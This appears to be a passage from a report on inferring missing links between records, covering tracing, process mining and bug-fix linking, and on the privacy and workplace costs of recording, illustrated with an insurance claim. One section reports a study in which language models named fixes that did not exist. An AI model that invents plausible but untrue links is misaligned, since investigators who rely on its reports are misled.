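For the third step, TraceWeaver can calculate the average delay before it knows the matches, because the average is the same for every possible matching. If three requests arrive at 0, 10 and 20 milliseconds and three go out at 5, 12 and 31, the average arrival is at 10 and the average departure is at 16, so the average delay is 6 milliseconds however the requests are paired. TraceWeaver also roughly estimates how much the delays vary, then improves both estimates with each round.

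On small test applications, TraceWeaver matched 93% of requests correctly, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. On traces from Alibaba, its accuracy was between 80% and 99%. The Alibaba data was a 0.5% sample, so its requests were far apart in time and easy to match. Ashok and colleagues simulated heavier loads by moving the requests closer together, and accuracy fell as the load rose.

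TraceWeaver also gives each program a confidence score, based on how many of its requests got their first-choice match. The scores correlated closely with actual accuracy (0.89), so engineers could use them to decide where to add proper tracing first.

The method assumes that a program replies only after all the work it started has finished. The payment firm breaks this assumption when it replies "accepted" and then holds the money overnight for a fraud check. TraceWeaver would exclude the check from its candidates because the check ended after the reply.

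Another danger is inferring a cause where there was none. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,088 calls between programs at a large video platform that appeared to have no parent. In 53.3% of cases, no user request had caused the call or developers had detached it on purpose. Only 15.6% of the calls belonged to a request but had lost their context. The rest mostly came from configuration problems or from the way the system labelled its callers. A method that found a parent for every such call would therefore add many false links.

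Dang and colleagues' system tells these cases apart by experiment. It sends test requests to a program and checks which calls appear only then and not when the program is idle. This is stronger evidence than a timing score, but an insurer can't repeat an adjuster's afternoon of work to see which calls happen again.

### Grouping business events into cases

Process mining uses the event logs of an organisation's software to study how the organisation works. Its methods need every event to have a case number, such as a claim number, but logs from several systems often lack one. *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization* (Bayomie, Di Ciccio and Mendling, 2022) presents a way to assign the numbers afterwards.

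The program needs a model of the process that specifies, for example, that an approval comes before a payment. It starts with a rough assignment of events to cases and changes it a little at a time. It ranks changes first by how well the resulting assignment fits the process model, then by how few rules about the data it breaks, and then by how similar each activity's duration is across cases. It sometimes accepts a worse assignment to avoid getting stuck on the first reasonable one.

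Bayomie and colleagues tested how accuracy changes as a log gets busier, using simulated cases:

| Change in the log | Drop in cases rebuilt exactly | Drop in similarity of the step sequences |
|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 1,000 cases | about 19% | about 4% |
| Cases start 32 times as often | about 18% | about 2% |

The program could still identify typical sequences of steps after it had begun to mix up individual cases. A manager who wants to know how claims usually proceed might not notice the mix-ups, but an investigator looking into one claim could get events from another.

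They also removed the case numbers from four real logs and tried to restore them. The largest log had 21,861 loan applications and more than 700,000 events. There, using ten rules about the data, such as that the requested amount stays the same throughout a case, raised the number of exactly rebuilt cases by about 46%. These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers derived both the rules and the process models from the original logs, which still had the case numbers. A firm that had never recorded the numbers would need another source for its rules.

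A rule about amounts could also lead to a wrong match in the insurance claim. If the rule were that the garage's estimate and the ticket should show the same price, the program would count the difference between 4,900 and 9,400 as evidence against the correct match. It might then attach the estimate to another claim whose price really was 4,900. Both claims would look consistent, and the typing error would go unnoticed.

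Logs from several organisations need methods that can handle different formats. Bayomie and colleagues describe an earlier framework, EDImine, which uses rules written by the user to group the structured messages that firms exchange electronically into cases. It works only for this type of message. In an ordinary email, an order number may be anywhere in the text or missing. *A Generalized Fellegi-Sunter Framework for Multiple Record Linkage* (2012) uses homicide records to show that record linkage can also cover more than two files at once. An investigator could use such a method to compare the insurer's tickets, the phone log and the garage's job list together.

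Most of these methods work on a finished log. Helal and Awad (2020), in *Correlating Unlabeled Events at Runtime*, instead assign case numbers as events arrive and give each assignment a trust percentage. An insurer could then ask the adjuster about a match with a low percentage the same day, before the adjuster forgets.

### Linking bug reports to code changes

Researchers have mainly used software projects to test methods for inferring links between things that people write. The task is to find the code change that fixed a reported bug when the programmer didn't mention the report's number.

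Early tests overstated how accurately missing links could be inferred. EALink, a leading method, had been tested with 99 wrong candidates for each bug report, however busy the project was. Huang, Widyasari and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Back to the Basics*, using every change made in the year after each report as a candidate. On the same projects, EALink's first choice was right for 28% of reports, down from 54%.

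Huang and colleagues then built a method that searches for changes with similar text and has a language model, GPT-4o, rank the results. Its first choice was right for 75% of reports across 20 projects. Similar text alone isn't enough to identify the right change. For example, one report asked for an upgrade to version 11 of a component called nb-javac. The most similar change mentioned nb-javac several times, but it was for version 12 of the Java toolkit, and the real fix was a different change.

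Newer models do better, but so do some simple methods. *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (Morgan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1 with RCLinker, a 2015 method that combines many small decision trees, on 41,203 bug reports and other tasks from three collections of projects. GPT-5.1's first choice was right in 82% to 95% of cases and RCLinker's in 84% to 95%. RCLinker does well because it also uses the time between the report and the change, and whether the same people were involved.

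Kumar, Mondal and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in *LinkRank* when they tried to recover all the changes for each report instead of just one. On one project, PyTorch, their method scored 50% with text alone and 76% when they added times and details of the changed files. The score combines the share of proposed links that were right with the share of true links found. For the insurance claim, this suggests that a phone log with accurate times and names may be more useful than it looks, even without the content of the calls.

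The time window limits which links any of these methods can find. In Morgan and colleagues' study, a window of one year after a report caught 97% of the true links in one collection but only 92% in another. Catching 99% required a window of up to 35 months, and every extra month added wrong candidates.

All these accuracy figures come from changes where the programmer did write the report's number. Researchers hide the number from the method, then use it as the right answer. Programmers who leave the number out may also write vaguer descriptions, so the links that are really missing could be harder to recover. Some of the answers are also wrong. Morgan and colleagues checked 400 by hand and found 13 errors.

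### Do language models invent links?

The tests above always had a correct match to find, but Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?*, included cases that had none. They labelled 1,051 bug reports and other issues by hand, each with one or more proposed code changes that mentioned it. The task was to pick the change that had fixed the problem or answer "no fix", which the instructions explicitly allowed. The hardest cases were 60 reports where the project had accepted related changes, perhaps ones that only added tests, but none of them had solved the problem.

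| Method | Found the fix | Recognised that there was none | Correct on all test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a phrase such as "fixes #12" | 41% | 95% | 57% |
| Always pick an accepted change | 83% | 0% | 79% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95% | 13% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 53% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 62% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 88% | 93% |

Language models supply plausible but untrue links, and some do it far more than others. Qwen3-4B named a fix in 47% of the cases that had none, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. This difference is almost invisible in the overall scores because such cases were a small part of the test. There were only 60 of them, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between these two models is too large to be chance. Claude Sonnet 5's caution also led it to miss slightly more real fixes.

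False claims in the text can mislead a model. One accepted change was described as fixing a report about slowness, but its author also wrote that it "does not fix the slowness in itself". A search for key phrases would accept the link between the change and the report, and a model would have to detect the contradiction to reject it. Similarly, the note "price confirmed with garage" in an insurer's records could lead a model to infer that someone had called the garage, even if nobody had.

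The wording of the instructions also affected the results. One version let the models choose a change that the project hadn't formally accepted if a maintainer said its contents had been added another way. Only 1% of the real fixes needed this exception, but Qwen3-4B wrongly chose such changes 83 times with it and 13 times without it. Mahmud and colleagues recommend enforcing rules of this kind in code. Before giving a model the list of calls, an insurer could likewise use code to remove every call that started after the price was entered.

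Zhu and Pu's experiments showed a similar tendency. A model that reconstructs events should therefore be able to answer "unknown", and the insurer should test it on cases where that answer is correct. Inferring links is also easier in software projects, because there is a lot of text on both sides of the link. A model could probably infer links from emails or call transcripts too, but a bare phone log contains very little text.

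### Why people are harder to match than programs

Delays explain much of the difference. The number of plausible causes for an event is roughly the rate at which possible causes arrive, multiplied by the range of possible delays. If a program receives 100 requests a second and responds to each within 10 milliseconds, each response has about one plausible cause. If 40 claims a day need approval and an approval can take up to three days, each approval has up to 120 plausible causes, judging by timing alone. Knowing the average delay hardly narrows them down when some adjusters answer in a minute and others take days.

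Missing links are harder to infer when cases are similar. On a quiet day, the adjuster's name and the garage's number might be enough to identify a call. After a hailstorm, the same adjuster could speak to the same garage a dozen times about dented cars with similar prices.

If a conversation left no record, the right answer isn't among the candidates. Suppose the adjuster used a personal mobile phone to ask the garage about the driver's car, and the logged call that ended at 14:10 was to the same garage about a different car. That call would still get a score of 15.4. The 99% depends on the assumption that one of the logged calls supplied the price, and nothing in the phone log would show that the assumption was false. To allow for this, the insurer would need to know how often adjusters get prices in other ways.

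### False links and missed links

An inferred record can contain false links, which join records that don't belong together, and it can miss links between records that do. A stricter threshold for accepting a link reduces false links but increases missed ones. Which error matters more depends on what the insurer wants to know.

A moderate number of random false links does little harm when the aim is to learn about patterns. Ashok and colleagues simulated a company that sends some of its users to a new version of a service and wants to know if they are happier with it. When 90% of requests were matched to the right version, the company could detect an improvement by sending 2% of traffic to the new one. Without any matching, it had to send 20%. Missed links can do more harm than false ones, because a strict threshold for accepting links tends to reject the complicated cases and leave mostly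 simple ones.

False links are worse when the purpose is to assign blame. If 95% of 1,000 inferred links are right, the insurer can safely estimate how soon adjusters enter a price after a call. But 50 are wrong, and any one of them could make an adjuster appear to have ignored a quote that was for somebody else's car. The error rate may also be higher than 5% among the claims an investigator looks at, because these methods favour typical delays and matching amounts, and claims that went wrong often have unusual delays or amounts that don't match.

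Missed links and false links can both mislead an investigator, but a false link also fills the visible gap that could have prompted someone to ask questions.

For this reason, the insurer should keep inferred links distinct from recorded ones. OpenTelemetry's span links can have attributes, so a developer could label a link as inferred and add its probability and the evidence behind it. An investigator could then treat the 14:10 call as a lead, phone the garage and ask what price it gave that afternoon.

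## What a joined trace leaves out and what it costs

Suppose every firm passed on the identifiers, kept its records and shared them, and the insurer recorded all its telephone calls. An investigator could trace the payment of 9,400 back to a recording in which a garage employee says "4,900", and to the adjuster's entry of 9,400 two minutes later. The investigator would know where the figure changed, but not why the adjuster approved a price almost twice the quote. The adjuster would also have had every call, click and message at work recorded.

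### Traceability and justification

The links in the trace would show that the approval released the payment, but not whether the insurer had good grounds to pay. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) makes this distinction for software, separating how records relate to one another (traceability) from whether the evidence available at the time supported a decision (justifiability). A test for justifiability can therefore fail and block the decision.

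Azarang studied the point at which a company moves a new version of an AI system from testing into use. This step is justifiable, on Azarang's definition, if four conditions hold:

1. The company releases the same file that it tested.
2. The model version, instructions, tools and other settings that shape the system's behaviour also match.
3. The test results come from that version and not from an earlier one.
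4. Someone with the right authority approved that version, in the right order relative to the evidence.

In the case that prompted the study, release software had used 14 evidence records to approve an AI system. The field that should have identified the tested version was empty in all 14, and none of the software's checks detected this.

Azarang then examined the public documentation of 47 platforms to find out what they record by default:

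| Recorded by default | Software delivery platforms (20) | Model and agent platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| A hash of the released file | 5 | 7 |
| A hash of all the settings that shape behaviour | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the model and agent platforms give each configuration a version number, but the number can stay the same while something it refers to changes. Several platforms record who requested a release but not who approved it. None checks whether the approval came after the evidence it relied on.

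The approval figures are rough. Azarang used Anthropic's Claude to grade each platform twice. For the model and agent platforms, the two approval gradings initially agreed in only 16 of 27 cases. Documentation may also differ from what a platform records.

Azarang also looked at 15 public software projects that had adopted tools for signing statements about how they build their files. Seven published no built files on the release page, so nobody could check the statements there. The files were on separate registries, and nothing in the records linked the two. Azarang could check seven other projects, and five of those had complete evidence.

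The insurer could apply a similar test to claims, for example by letting the agent pay only if the claim file contains a garage estimate for the same amount, dated before the approval. The 9,400 payment would have failed this test, which needs far fewer records than a full trace. But the test wouldn't show the adjuster's reasons. Azarang's fourth condition likewise doesn't depend on whether the approver considered the evidence or clicked out of habit.

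### Accidents without a single chain

Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research, studies how people keep complex systems working when conditions change. Some of its best-known researchers think a causal chain is the wrong way to explain an accident. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that serious accidents need several failures together, so picking one as the "root cause" is a mistake. Erik Hollnagel and colleagues, in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), argue that success and failure both come from people constantly adjusting their work to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments usually help but occasionally combine badly.

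The overpayment could easily fit this description. The adjuster may have taken the price by telephone because a written estimate takes two days. The garage may have stopped sending estimates because adjusters rarely read them. The ticket had no field for the source of a price, and the approval page had only one figure. Each of these arrangements is reasonable by itself, and a change to almost any of them might have prevented the error or caught it. A chain from the typing error to the payment would leave most of them out. (When the harm comes from many reasonable actions and no mistake at all, as with the shopping agents that Reid and colleagues describe, a chain is even less useful.)

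Hollnagel also distinguishes between work as people imagine it and work as people do it. A trace's designer has to decide in advance what counts as a step, so the trace will tend to reflect the work as imagined. An adjuster who checks prices by asking the colleague at the next desk may be doing something useful that no span records.

These are good arguments against stopping at the first error in a trace, but weaker arguments against having the trace. Investigators can follow the links in a joined record beyond a single chain, to the other claims the adjuster was handling and the other prices the garage gave that week. They can also compare the overpaid claim with 1,000 claims that went well, in line with the great weight Hollnagel's approach puts on studying ordinary success. If adjusters had entered most of the prices in those claims straight after a call, with no written estimate, the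 shortcut would look like normal practice rather than one person's lapse.

A joined record also helps investigators find the people who can explain these adjustments, as the bug records did for Aranda and Venolia.

This reply answers only part of the objection. A detailed record draws attention to whatever it contains, and hindsight makes the error stand out. The investigator knows that 9,400 is wrong, but the adjuster saw it as one plausible price among many.

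### How people react to being recorded

Recording also changes the work. In 1993, the researcher Philip Agre used the word "capture" for the way organisations rearrange tasks so that computers can track them. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, extend the idea to records that make organisations answerable for their algorithms. They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems:

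| What respondents reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping changed their organisation | 58 (50 of them called the changes positive) |
| Their organisation uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22 |
| Their organisation has to record things it would prefer not to | 16 |

Some of these changes were what the organisations wanted. One respondent wrote that employees became "more careful" when recording orders and customer details. Others described colleagues who became depressed or less active in their work, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Another respondent had seen people change records in bulk to meet their targets, then change them back after the audit.

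The survey can't show how many insurance adjusters would resist a trace. Most respondents had five years' experience or less, and they were describing their colleagues' behaviour. The questions also covered algorithmic systems in general. But almost a quarter of respondents reported seeing resistance, so an insurer should probably expect some.

Staff who resist a logging requirement can make a trace less accurate without leaving a gap in it. Suppose the insurer requires a logged call to the garage before anyone enters a price. A busy adjuster could ring the garage, hang up after ten seconds and enter the price of the last similar repair. The trace would be complete, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the price came from the garage.

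Employers may respond to evasion by recording more. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of "coffee badging", in which employees who must come to the office tap their entry cards and soon leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which requires tracking when people leave as well as when they arrive.

*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) discusses the underlying trade-off. Much work is invisible to the people who manage it. Making it visible can bring recognition and resources, but it also makes surveillance easier and adds paperwork. One of the paper's examples is a classification of nursing tasks, which could give nurses credit for work that hospital records had ignored. If the list were very detailed, it could also let managers time and ration each task.

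Recording an adjuster's telephone calls can help and harm in the same way. If a call to a garage uncovers a wrong price, the insurer's statistics may show only that this adjuster closes fewer claims per day. A record of the call would help to explain the difference. But a manager could also use it to set a three-minute limit on calls, and adjusters might respond by first dropping the questions that catch errors.

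### Penalties for unrecorded messages

It is hard to keep work inside recorded channels, even when the law requires records. Regulators require US financial firms to preserve many of their business communications, but staff at dozens of firms used personal texts and apps such as WhatsApp. The investment bank Piper Sandler had broadly banned unapproved channels, but some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing the ban also used them, according to the US derivatives regulator (CFTC, 2024).

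The SEC and CFTC penalties add up to about $3.5 billion. In April, the SEC (2026) counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year. The CFTC had imposed over $1.23 billion on 28 institutions by late 2024, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The trade publication Compliance Week gives a combined total of nearly $3.6 billion. Banking Dive reports that several of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, paid $200 million each.

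The totals have probably stopped growing quickly. Banking Dive noted in September 2025 that new CFTC penalties for such messaging were much smaller than before. The SEC's current leadership has disowned the agency's earlier cases, saying they found no direct harm to investors and were based on a misinterpretation of the law. In November, the SEC (2026) reported that civil penalties for all types of violation totalled $343 million in its 2026 fiscal year. The agency is also considering changes to the record-keeping rules for brokers, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

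The SEC's point about harm is hard to assess, because missing messages can't be checked for harmful content. We also can't tell from the penalties why people left the approved channels. Some may have had something to hide, but many were probably just using the app their clients preferred. Either way, their conversations were missing from the firm's records. An insurer has far less power over its adjusters' phones than these regulators have over banks, and even the SEC exempted some spoken and unstructured communication from its audit trail of securities orders.

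### Confidential business and personal data

A joined trace gives each firm information about the others. If the insurer collects traces from 200 garages, it could work out how quickly each garage answers, how often it revises an estimate and how low a price it will accept, then use this in the next contract negotiation. Some respondents to Chappidi and colleagues' survey worried that leaked records would help their competitors. As precedent for a partner misusing such data, the paper cites reporting that Amazon used sales data from independent sellers on its site to identify profitable markets and launch competing products.

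Most of the people in the trace never agreed to be recorded. In the survey, 41% of organisations recorded information about users and 29% recorded information about other organisations' employees. In the insurance claim, the insurer's recording would include the garage employee's voice. If the driver mentioned an injury, it would also include health data, which EU law protects more strictly.

EU data protection law requires an organisation to collect personal data for specific purposes, limit it to what is necessary for those purposes and delete it when it is no longer needed. These rules are hard to follow when tracing, because nobody knows in advance which records an investigation will need. Chappidi and colleagues expect organisations to be tempted to collect widely first and cut back later, which may break the rules. Another risk is that organisations will use the records for new purposes.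 Only 18% of respondents said re-use was a concern at their organisation, although 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance.

Consent rarely solves the problem at work, since employees can't easily refuse. Employers also have to be open about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company dismissed an employee after reading his private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the national courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the company had warned him about the monitoring.

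The insurer might also take on much heavier legal duties than it has for the claims agent if it fed its traces into a program for rating adjusters. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate employees, but not agents that handle car claims.

Giving each person only the part of the record they need can reduce exposure. Shi and DiFranzo suggest separate views of the same action, linked by one identifier. A developer might see every step, while someone affected by the action might see only what was done, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. This limits who sees the data, but the insurer still has to collect and protect the full record.

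### Recording the handoff and asking about the rest

An insurer could instead collect less. For each handoff, it would record who was involved, when it happened, which item it concerned and which action followed. It wouldn't record calls or copy messages into the trace. If something went wrong, an investigator would use the handoff records to find the right people and ask them about the rest. For the insurance claim, the records might look like this:

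| When | Who | Item | Action that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 14:10 | garage to adjuster, by telephone | repair price for this claim | adjuster entered a price at 14:12 |
| Thursday, 09:30 | adjuster to agent, on the approval page | payment request for this claim | agent sent the payment instruction |
| Thursday, 09:31 | agent to payment firm | payment number | payment firm accepted the instruction |

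Software could fill in nearly all of this. The adjuster would only have to confirm which claim the call was about. If each confirmation took 15 seconds, the whole office would spend ten minutes a day confirming 40 claims.

The evidence for this approach is indirect. Interviews filled gaps in the electronic records in Aranda and Venolia's study, and the players' accounts made the logs more useful in Bishop and colleagues' hospital game. But Aranda and Venolia also had full emails and documents, so the insurer would have to rely much more on interviews if it kept only handoff records.

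A handoff record should always identify the exact item, even if it leaves out the conversation about it, because the item's identity was the detail Zhu and Pu's models needed.

Interviews also have weaknesses, because people forget, leave the company or protect themselves. Azarang notes that auditing standards treat asking people as weak evidence, which auditors should combine with inspecting documents or repeating the work. An investigator should therefore use interviews to find documents as well as to hear explanations. People may also speak more freely if the insurer promises not to use handoff records in performance reviews, a kind of policy that Chappidi and colleagues suggest.

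Some work is dangerous enough to justify recording the content as well. Airliners record what pilots say in the cockpit, but the recorder keeps only the last two hours on many aircraft, or 25 hours on newer ones, and international rules restrict how investigators and courts may use the recordings. An insurer would find it harder to justify such recording for car repairs.

In the claim, the handoff records would lead the investigator to the garage and its estimate within minutes. The adjuster might then mention the similar car from three weeks earlier, which would not be in any trace.

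Without a recording, the investigator couldn't tell whether the adjuster had misheard the price or mistyped it. If the garage had written nothing down, the investigator might not be able to establish what price it had quoted. A chat with a colleague about the claim would be missing too, unless somebody remembered it. And the investigation might never start, because the handoff records contain no amounts for a program to compare.
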